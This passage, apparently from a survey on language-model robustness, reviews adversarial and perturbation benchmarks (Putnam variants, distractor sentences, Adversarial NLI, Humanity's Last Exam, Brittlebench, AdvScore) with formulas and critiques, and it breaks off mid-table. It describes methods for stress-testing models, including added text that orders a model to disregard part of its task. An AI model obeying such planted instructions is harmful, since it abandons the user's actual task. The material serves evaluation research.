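Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that the hard variants in MATH-Perturb mix the type of change with an increase in difficulty. They altered all 1,051 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for American and Canadian university students, in two ways. One gives variables and other quantities new names, which can be misleading words or random strings of letters. The other rewrites the mathematical setting so that the answer changes but the proof follows the same steps in the same order.

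| Model | Original | Random names | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% |

A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the same weakness in a smaller test. Its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9% on 76 problems with a new setting, and from 58.8% to 47.1% on 85 problems with random names.

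The new settings often made the problems harder too. In the paper's main example, about the best shape for a buoy, the original answer is the simple ratio $\frac{2}{5}\sqrt{5}$, while the rewritten problem ends in a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues had a language model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing other models' results. It rated 487 rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 unchanged. On the unchanged pairs, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with about 10 points over all problems. Renaming lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 points on the same pairs.

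Much of the original drop therefore seems to come from harder mathematics. The drop on these pairs is also smaller partly because the models' scores had less room to fall, as they solved 21.5% of the originals there but about 28% of all originals. Still, a model's judgement of difficulty can be wrong, and 3.4 points is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the strongest models' main remaining weakness is carrying a proof plan into a new setting.

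### Irrelevant additions

The sentence about Governor Hale's Harrisburg Address, which could distract a model from the Gettysburg question, follows a recipe by Jia and Liang:

1. Replace key words in the question with similar ones, such as "Gettysburg" with "Harrisburg".
2. Invent a wrong answer of the right type, such as "Governor Hale".
3. Combine the two into a statement.
4. Have people correct the language, then add the sentence to the passage.

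In 2017 this reduced the average score of sixteen reading-comprehension systems from 75% to 36%.

Irrelevant facts have a similar effect in arithmetic. In the problem about Janet's ducks, she sells nine eggs at $2 each and earns $18. If the problem adds that two of those eggs are smaller than the others, the answer is still $18, but a model that uses every number may subtract two eggs and answer $14. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of tests from 2024, adding a single clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by as much as 65%.

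Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned such additions into a graded test. It starts with 100 school maths problems and adds plausible but irrelevant sentences at five levels of severity. If $\text{acc}(L_k)$ is a model's accuracy at level $k$ and $\text{acc}(L_0)$ its accuracy on the original problems, the model's collapse point is

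$$\min\{k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.8 \cdot \text{acc}(L_0)\}$$

A model that solves 95% of the originals thus collapses at the first level where it solves fewer than 76%. GPT-4o mini collapsed when problems contained extra context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still performed well. All four models in the study, however, collapsed when the added text contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard part of the task.

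This study tested models released in 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 ignore distractions. Smaller models seem particularly vulnerable to them. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), distractors lowered the accuracy of small reasoning models more than any other change tested.

Distractors fall between changes to surface form and changes to content. Like a typo, a distractor preserves the question, its answer and all the information needed to reach it. But it also adds new information, which the reader has to understand to see that it doesn't matter. Correcting the spelling or rewording the distractor wouldn't remove that difficulty.

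The Harrisburg sentence resembles the question, so it easily fools a system that matches words. The detail about small eggs doesn't resemble the question at all, and to ignore it, a model has to know that eggs sold at a fixed price bring in the same amount whatever their size. A careful person might even wonder whether the writer meant to imply a lower price for small eggs, in which case the addition has made the question less clear.

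### Writing against one model after another

The quiz writers worked against fixed systems. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of writing and replaced the target model as soon as writers had learned to defeat it. Each writer received a short passage and wrote a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. If the model chose the wrong label, other people checked whether the writer's label was right. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and started the next round.

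Asking people to write examples that the latest model gets wrong keeps the task constant while the examples change with the model's weaknesses. It doesn't control which weaknesses writers find, so one example may depend on arithmetic and the next on an unusual phrase. Human checks of the labels are essential, because the model disagrees with the writer both when an attack succeeds and when the writer's label is wrong.

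Some of the difficulty carries over between models. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo and colleagues had people write reading-comprehension questions against three systems of different strength. The strongest, RoBERTa, couldn't answer some of these questions after ordinary training. Training it on questions written against a much weaker system raised its score on those it had missed to 39.9%, compared with 41.0% after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. The question writers had evidently found some weaknesses that both systems shared.

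In 2020, GPT-3 got only about 40% of the third-round examples in Adversarial NLI right, when guessing would give 33%. Models of 2026 are far more capable and may have seen the examples in training, so GPT-3's score is no guide to how well they would do. Developers now rarely publish Adversarial NLI scores for their leading models, so we can learn little from it about what those models still get wrong.

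### Questions kept because models failed them

For Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025, specialists submitted difficult questions from their fields. The organisers kept only those that several leading models had failed and that expert reviewers then approved. The exam has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages.

Most people would fail nearly all of the exam's questions, because each requires specialist knowledge. The exam therefore measures how much expertise a model has. Unlike the Quizbowl questions, it doesn't reveal a gap between models and ordinary people. Few of its questions are adversarial examples unless "a competent person" means a specialist in the relevant field.

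The filter also makes the first scores misleadingly low. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. It fails about 500 on the first attempt, and the filter keeps those for the test. On a second attempt, the model answers about 250 of them correctly, although it has learned nothing. Part of any early improvement on such a test therefore comes from how the questions were selected.

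The filter is especially likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

The first models tested scored below 10%. By November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, a rise too large for selection alone to explain. That score predates the strongest models of 2026, so it may no longer be the state of the art.

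### Programs that rewrite problems to be harder

Writing hard questions by hand is slow, and a question that is hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, therefore trained a language model to rewrite maths problems. They first had 35 models answer 2,000 questions and estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory. They then used these estimates to train a second program to predict which of two questions is harder. It was only moderately good at this, scoring 72 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

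Let $q$ be the original question, $q'$ its rewrite and $p(q', q)$ the predicted probability that the rewrite is harder. GPT-5 mini also checked each rewrite for mistakes, which gave $R_{\text{cor}} = 1$ for a valid question and −1 for a faulty one. The rewriting model's reward was

$$R = 0.5\,[\,p(q',q) - p(q,q')\,] + 0.5\,R_{\text{cor}}$$

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, a valid rewrite earns 0.8 and a faulty one −0.2.

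The researchers applied the rewriting model to 30 problems from AIME and 40 from AMC, another American mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems some of the models solved.

| Model | AIME, original | AIME, rewritten | AMC, original | AMC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 30 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 26 | 40 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 | 11 | 35 | 33 |
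| Llama 4 Scout | 9 | 1 | 23 | 18 |

Li and colleagues report an average drop of 21.7% relative to the original scores, a measure by which Llama 4 Scout's fall from nine AIME problems solved to one counts as 89%. GPT-5 solved two fewer problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved as many as before, so the rewriting hardly affected the best models of 2025. GPT-5 had also helped filter out faulty rewrites, which may have favoured it slightly.

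The rewrites often change several things at once. In one original problem, the solver must find how many draws of ten marbles from a bag of 100 give a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The rewrite raises the chance to 99%, clarifies how the marbles go back into the bag, and prescribes two approximations. With these, the solver only needs the smallest $n$ for which $100\,e^{-n/10} \le 0.01$, which is 93. The rewrite is arguably easier because the solver no longer has to find a method.

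Li and colleagues count new numbers and distracting information as surface changes, along with rewording. About 44% of the rewrites combine surface changes with changes that affect the reasoning. Models also did worse on rewrites with only surface changes, which the researchers take as evidence of poor robustness. But new numbers change the content and can make a calculation harder, so these results don't show that wording caused the errors.

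*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that targets one model at a time, rewriting a problem over several rounds until that model fails. The paper reports failure rates above 60% on two maths benchmarks for every model but one. Repeated attempts give a model more chances to fail, so the researchers ran a control experiment to check that the rewriting, and not just the repetition, caused the failures.

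## How to measure whether wording or content caused a failure

Two tests help explain why a model gets a question wrong: rewording the question to see whether the answer changes, and giving it to people to see whether they do better. *Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta, turns the first test into a measure. AdvScore, which Sung and colleagues introduced in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measures the performance gap between people and models. The two measure different things, so a high value on one is little indication of the value on the other.

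### Splitting the variance of right and wrong answers

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if a model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of these values is 0 when all answers are right or all are wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half are right. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\right)}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\right]}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

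$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions. It is large when a model gets some questions right in nearly every wording and others wrong in nearly every wording. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance within a question, which is large when the model's answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as the wording changes. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the total variance.

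Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.5 |

Eight of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shares in the last column differ from the overall share of 0.5 by 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Averaging the squared differences gives $V_{\text{item}} = (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.125$. The answers to a question with share $p$ have a variance of $p(1-p)$, so $V_{\text{prompt}} = (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125$, which means wording accounts for half of the total variance.

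With each wording, the model gets two of the four questions right, so its average accuracy never changes. Someone who compared only average scores would conclude that wording made no difference, although for two of the questions it determined whether the model answered correctly.

The brittleness score is a share of variance, however, so it can be high even when a model makes very few errors. If a model answers the four questions correctly 4, 4, 4 and 3 times, it makes one mistake in 16 answers, but its brittleness is 80%. Most of its small variance lies within a question because it gets no question consistently wrong. The score therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

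### What Brittlebench found

The researchers used six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They altered the prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing function words such as "of", merged words, split words, and two kinds of extra spaces
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
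- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- **Paraphrases:** new words, a new sentence structure or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o

The table shows how many points of accuracy some of the models lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
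| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Every model, whatever its size, lost between 6 and 10 points to word-level changes. These figures are for the worst of six changes, some of which were severe. The typo program's default settings gave each word a 50% chance of damage and each character the same chance, whereas Zhu and colleagues damaged one word in ten. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.28 points to these typos and 6.49, its largest loss, to random runs of extra spaces.

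Paraphrasing hardly changed most models' scores, though GPT-4o's standard phrasing may have made the questions easier. GPT-5 was the exception: its score fell by 5.66 points with new sentence structures, 4.83 with new words and 4.55 with free rewording.

Wording may not have caused these losses. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation, and its clean score was below that of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. GPT-5 also lost similar amounts to several other mild changes, including spaces around punctuation marks (3.68), a persona (4.01) and an emotional appeal (4.07), although padding hardly affected it. Since such different changes lowered the score by similar amounts, the losses may have another cause. For example, a program may have extracted the answers differently in those runs than in the clean and padded ones. The results also don't show how GPT-5 performs when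 it reasons normally.

The averages also depend on the choice of tests. When the researchers resampled the six tests, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrases ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. For word-level changes, the interval ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, so it isn't clear that GPT-5 is more vulnerable to these changes.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and for more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A single kind of wording change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places. With typos, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order.

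Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but improved its robustness only slightly. In a separate analysis of typos, missing function words and extra spaces, it lost 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 without.

### Did the altered questions keep their answers?

The researchers used almost the same criterion set out earlier for meaning-preserving changes, and they kept typos out of equations. They then used GPT-5 to check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes, and it marked only five as failing the criterion. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

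This check is more careful than those in most typo studies, but the experts compared each altered question with its original. Someone who has just read "photosynthesis" will recognise a badly damaged version that they might not have recognised on its own. The study doesn't report how many of the altered questions people could answer, so some of the drop in accuracy from heavy typos may come from questions that people would also have failed.

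### Why a large wording share can leave the average almost unchanged

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a much smaller effect of wording. On 200 MMLU questions, differences between four versions of the instructions explained 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

This doesn't contradict the finding that wording accounts for about half of the variance in *Brittlebench*. Messing varied the instructions and left the questions alone, which is a milder change. The two percentages also refer to different variances, since Messing analysed the uncertainty of the average score and *Brittlebench* the variance of single answers. For $N$ questions and $V$ wordings, the variance of the average is roughly

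$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{wording}}}{NV}$$

The middle term covers wordings that are harder for all questions alike. The last term covers wordings that help with some questions and hurt with others. It accounts for the whole wording effect in the four-question example. With 200 questions and four wordings, its share would fall from half of the variance of single answers to a fifth of the variance of the average, because the gains and losses largely cancel.

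A larger test doesn't solve the problem of wording. Adding questions shrinks the terms in the formula that contain $N$, but the middle term stays the same if every question uses the same template.

### What else looks like brittleness

A model can give different answers to the same question even when the wording doesn't change, because most systems choose their words partly at random. *Brittlebench* used one run per wording, so this randomness counts as sensitivity to wording. The researchers therefore call their wording share an upper bound. To separate the two, one would have to repeat each wording several times and split the variance into three parts. If $R$ is the run,

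$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_{j,R}[Y]\right) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[\operatorname{Var}_j\left(\mathbb{E}_R[Y]\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y)\right]$$

The middle part is now only the effect of wording, and the last part is the variation between identical runs. Here are two invented questions, each with ten runs per wording. The first four columns of numbers show how many of the ten answers were right.

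| Question | A | B | C | D | Variance from wording | Variance from reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to one wording | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Unstable in every wording | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.245 |

With a single run per wording, both questions could easily produce three right answers and one wrong one. The repeated runs show that wording C causes most of the wrong answers to one question, and that changing the wording has almost no effect on the other.

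Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in comparisons between pairs of models, reruns typically caused more variation than the choice of questions. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from reruns was usually more than twice as large. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On a programming test, reruns caused more variation at a temperature of 0.8, while the choice of questions caused more at 0.2.

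The researchers at Meta ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness. However, Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy still varied at that setting, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

Guessing also inflates the wording share, which matters most for separating wording from content. If a model knows nothing about a topic and guesses independently each time among four options, it has a 25% chance of being right on each wording. With 16 versions of each question, about 94% of the variance in its scores would lie within questions. The model would seem extremely sensitive to wording, although its problem is missing knowledge. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help, since any small change in the text may tip a model with no real preference towards a different option.

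Guessing may explain why wording accounted for more than half of the variance on GPQA. Its graduate-level questions are hard for small models, which probably guess at many of them. The researchers instead attribute the result to saturation, meaning that the models are all so good that only robustness still separates them. That explanation is more plausible for MMLU.

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), human annotators marked the answers that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave under 12 prompt templates. The marks were the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the school science questions from ARC, but for only 52% of the harder questions from GPQA. The templates changed only the instructions and the answer format, so the lower consistency on GPQA seems to come from the questions themselves.

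The scoring method can also make a model look brittle. Hua and colleagues compared rigid scoring rules with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under the rigid rules, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point when the language model judged the answers. Messing found a similar effect with a fifth version of the MMLU instructions. This version didn't ask for a single letter, so many answers were cut off before they reached one. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the instructions from 2.7% to 70%.

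Some other results in *Brittlebench* probably have the same cause. Qwen3 32B solved only 65% of the clean problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although Zhuo and colleagues report that it scored 95.6% on GSM8K. Padding reduced its score to 20%. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes reduced its score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied split words such as "numbe r" into its code, which then failed to run even when the logic was right.

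### How AdvScore compares people with models

A gap between people and models says little unless we know how good the people and models are. Item response theory, a method that test designers use for school and university exams, estimates this from the pattern of answers. It treats people and models alike as test-takers. The probability that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\left(\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

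Here $\beta_i$ is the test-taker's skill, $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ is its discriminability, or how strongly the result depends on skill. A test-taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra point of skill raises this to 73% if $\gamma_j = 1$ and to 95% if $\gamma_j = 3$. A program fits all three quantities to the recorded answers.

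Discriminability helps identify bad questions. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", whose answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. It might have the same success rate as "Who founded Tbilisi?", but skill should help much less with the ambiguous question, so its discriminability $\gamma_j$ should be close to zero.

To calculate AdvScore, the researchers take the people whose skill is above the human average and the models whose skill is above the model average. Let $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ be the mean skills of these two groups. The margin of a question is the difference between their chances of answering it:

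$$\mu_j = \sigma\left(\gamma_j(\beta_H - \theta_j)\right) - \sigma\left(\gamma_j(\beta_M - \theta_j)\right)$$

A positive margin means that the question is easier for skilled people than for skilled models. The score then adjusts the margin in two ways:

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

The discount $\delta_j$ measures how much the predicted chances differ among the most skilled people, and the bonus $\kappa_j$ rewards discriminability. The researchers define $\kappa_j$ through an integral over all skill levels, but for this model the integral is simply $\gamma_j$, so

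$$\kappa_j = 1 - e^{-\gamma_j}$$

Suppose an invented question has $\theta_j = 0$ and $\gamma_j = 1.5$, and that skill is 1.0 for the skilled people and 0.2 for the skilled models. The people have an 81.8% chance of answering correctly and the models 57.4%, so the margin is 0.24. The bonus is $1 - e^{-1.5} = 0.78$. With a discount of 0.05, the score is $0.24/1.05 \times 1.78 = 0.41$.

The discount doesn't really penalise ambiguous questions, although it is meant to. If skill hardly affects the result, every expert has a predicted chance of about 50%, so the discount is close to zero. Experts' chances differ most on a clear question that separates good experts from very good ones. Ambiguous questions still get low scores, but mainly because their margins shrink along with $\gamma_j$.

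### Four datasets compared

Sung and colleagues applied the score to four sets of questions and statements, using the answers of people and of ten models released by 2024:

- **AdvQA**, their own set, contains 182 short trivia questions that experts wrote while seeing the answers of several systems. The researchers discarded more than half of the 399 questions they had collected, including those that an editor or the players found faulty.
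- **TrickMe** is the Quizbowl set by Wallace and colleagues.
- **FM2** consists of statements to judge as true or false, which people wrote as part of a game.
- **Bamboogle** combines two simple facts per question, as in "Who was the father of the father of psychoanalysis?"

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Discount | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
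| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores. Putting AdvQA's averages into the formula gives nearly the same result, $0.17/1.08 \times 1.93 = 0.30$. By this measure, only AdvQA and TrickMe were still adversarial in 2024, while skilled models did better than skilled people on the other two datasets.

The datasets were answered by different groups of people, which makes their scores harder to compare. Crowd workers answered the Bamboogle questions, and one responded "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. For AdvQA, eight teams of trivia experts also took part. Such experts would probably have done much better on Bamboogle, and its score might then have been positive. An AdvScore therefore depends on which people and models answered, as well as on the questions.

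Random variation between runs also affects this measure. Wang warns that this variation makes item response theory unreliable for language models, because a few answers aren't enough to tell whether a question is bad or the model got it wrong by chance.

### How adversarial datasets age

Sung and colleagues recalculated AdvScore for four question sets for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding the models released in that year. TrickMe started as the most adversarial set, but its score fell sharply even though its questions hadn't changed. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 on. AdvQA's score declined least and was the highest in 2024.

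The starting point for 2020 is weak because the only model in that year's calculation was DPR, a system for finding relevant passages. TrickMe's high score that year mostly shows that people were better than DPR. AdvQA also had an advantage because it was written in 2023, so later models had less opportunity to see its questions in training than TrickMe's, which had been public for years.

AdvQA's score of 0.31 is not evidence about current models, because the strongest systems in the comparison were GPT-4 and Llama 3. One question asks who is president of the country that the second letter in "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 stopped one step too early and answered "Russia". A strong model of 2026 would very likely get this right.

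Part of the decline comes from how people make such datasets. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, considers sets that contain only questions one system has failed. That system scores zero on them by design, and similar systems score low. A new system with different weaknesses will do better even if it is no more capable overall. Bowman adds that a person would also score zero on questions collected against them in this way, and that the score would not measure their ability.

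This objection applies only partly to TrickMe, because its writers could also submit questions that the target system answered correctly. But they wrote against a search program and a small neural network, so later models could avoid many of the traps just by working differently. AdvScore can't show how much of the decline comes from this difference, from better reasoning or from memorised questions.

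*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found, in a regression on benchmark properties, that age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with saturation. The decline of adversarial sets is therefore partly something that happens to tests in general.

### Why the gap alone can't identify the cause

AdvScore has no term for wording. Suppose skilled people have a 95% chance of correctly answering each of two questions, the typo version of the Gettysburg question and the question about the memorial, and an older model has a 40% chance on each. The margin is 0.55 for both. If the questions also have the same discriminability and discount, they get the same score, even though the difficulty comes from spelling in the first and an extra reasoning step in the second.

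Rewording a question without changing its meaning helps show whether its wording or its content caused a failure. If correcting "Amercian", "deliverd" and "Adress" raises the model's chance of answering correctly to 95%, the typos caused the failures. The memorial question could be reworded as "The 'I Have a Dream' speech took place at a memorial to which American president?" If the model's chance of answering correctly stays at 40%, the sentence structure was not the problem.

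*Brittlebench* has the opposite blind spot. A question that a model gets wrong in every wording adds nothing to $V_{\text{prompt}}$, and neither does one it always gets right. Its score can't show whether people would find the consistently failed questions easy. Each question therefore needs both tests, which gives four combinations:

| | The result changes with the wording | The result is the same in every wording |
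|---|---|---|
| **People do much better than the model** | Brittleness, as when a model fails only on the typo version of the Gettysburg question | Content-based difficulty for the model, as when it misses the memorial question however one words it |
| **People do no better than the model** | Unclear wording or guesswork, as with "Duba", which could mean Dubai or a Saudi city | A question that is easy for both or too hard for both, such as a specialist question that neither can answer |

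Only the questions in the upper row are adversarial examples, because people must be able to answer an adversarial example. Assigning a question to the left-hand column requires repeated runs, because guessing can also make a model's results vary from one wording to the next.

Sung and colleagues didn't reword their questions, and the researchers at Meta didn't measure how well people answered their altered questions. A study could combine the two methods by treating each wording as a separate question in item response theory and comparing the estimated difficulties $\theta_j$ for people and for models.

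*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) made such a comparison for models, using translations instead of rewordings. After adjusting for differences in overall skill, on average 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier in another language than in English. Across both tests, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a test-taker who would otherwise have had an even chance. These results show that the method can detect when the form of a question changes its difficulty. They can't be used to estimate the effect of rewording within English, because translation changes far more than a typo or a new sentence structure does, and models know some languages much better than others.

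The result of a rewording test also depends on the rewordings chosen. If the phrase "I Have a Dream" steers a model toward Martin Luther King Jr., every version that keeps the phrase may fail, and the failure will seem to depend less on wording than it does. Replacing the description of the site with "the Lincoln Memorial" would make the model answer correctly, but only because the question would then contain the answer.

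## Why surface attacks can miss failures of understanding

A model that answers the Gettysburg question correctly in every wording may still miss the memorial question. Wallace and colleagues based their case for human-written questions on gaps like this one. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack on the wording keeps the content fixed, so it tests only whether a model recovers the same content from a different surface form.
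2. A system can be indifferent to wording without understanding anything.
3. A model can fail on cleanly written text because of its content.
4. A rule for perturbing text finds only the failures it was built to produce.
5. Conclusion: passing surface tests is weak evidence of understanding.

A model understands a kind of question, in the modest sense needed here, if it gives the right answer because of the content, so that its answer stays the same when the question is reworded and changes when the correct answer changes. A surface test checks only whether the answer stays the same under rewording.

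An attack's success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that the attack turns into errors, so it leaves out questions the model already got wrong. Suppose two models answer 60 and 80 of 100 clean questions correctly, and typos then turn 3 and 4 of these answers into errors. The success rate is 5% for both, although one model failed 40 clean questions and the other failed 20. Their accuracy under attack does differ, at 57% and 76%, but they were already 20 points apart on the clean questions.

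### Systems that ignore wording by design

Belinkov and Bisk built a translation system, meanChar, that no scrambling of letters inside a word can affect. It represents each letter $c$ by a list of numbers $e(c)$ and a word of $n$ letters by their average:

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same representation. The rest of the system processes the sequence of words much as charCNN does. The table compares the two systems' BLEU scores for German when both systems are trained on clean text.

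| System | Clean | Fully random order | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| meanChar | 27.53 | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |

Someone who tested only scrambled words would call meanChar perfectly robust. Keyboard typos show the opposite, because a wrong letter changes the average.

The averaging also discards information needed to tell some words apart. The German words "sein" ("to be" or "his") and "eins" ("one") contain the same letters, so meanChar can distinguish them only by context. On Czech, it scored 3.73 on clean text and therefore also 3.73 on scrambled text, while charCNN scored 25.99 on clean text. MeanChar was perfectly robust to scrambling even though it could hardly translate Czech.

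A system can also learn to ignore letter order. When Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on fully scrambled words, the weights it applied to neighbouring letters became almost uniform, so it came close to averaging them.

Ignoring sentence structure has a similar effect. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about how an image classifier makes its decisions, such as what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. A language model turns each question into a database query. The researchers compared it with a pattern matcher that looks for trigger words and fills in a ready-made query.

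When Vasu and Mangannavar reworded questions, the pattern matcher returned the same result as before in 95.0% of cases and the language model in 94.1%. But on 500 questions in standard wording, the pattern matcher was right on only 74.4%, compared with 95.2% for the language model. On questions about combinations of objects, the pattern matcher was right 8% of the time. It did better than the language model on questions with faulty grammar, at 84.3% to 67.9%, because it never used the grammar, which they call "merely deafness to syntax". On misspelled questions, it scored 48.7% to the language model's 79.6%, since a misspelled trigger word no longer matches.

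*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) restates 103 mathematical theorems in up to eight ways and asks whether each statement is true. All the theorems are true, so a program that always answered "true" would get full marks for accuracy and consistency.

These systems are clearly not capable language models. They show that robustness to wording is possible without understanding, but not that today's models get their robustness this way.

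### Language models that overlook a change of meaning

If a model is robust partly because it ignores the text, it should also miss edits that matter. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested for this with 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. They edited the problem descriptions but always ran the models' programs against the tests for the original problems.

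In one condition, programs by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed about 85% of the time as more and more words were deleted from the description. In another, changing a key word, such as "maximum" to "minimum", reversed the task. About 46% of the programs still passed the original tests, so they solved a problem that the description no longer posed.

Much of this came from the name of the function the model had to write, which often hints at the task. With a neutral name, the pass rates fell to 65% with deleted words and 34% with reversed tasks. The models may also have recognised well-known problems from their training data.

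These figures are rough measures of how often models overlook meaning. When the name and description conflict, a person might be unsure which to follow. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the reversals, and some may have left the correct program unchanged. On the other hand, a program that fails the original tests may just be faulty, since the models also failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. The amount of deleted text is also unclear. Ismailov and Asanova put it at up to 90%, but their stated procedure, removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times, would remove about 65%.

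An older experiment gives clearer evidence that training for robustness can make a model overlook meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then attacked the models by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms. A synonym should leave the correct answer unchanged, so the synonym attack tests for oversensitivity and succeeds if the model changes its answer. An antonym should usually change the correct answer, so the antonym attack tests for overstability and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

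| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
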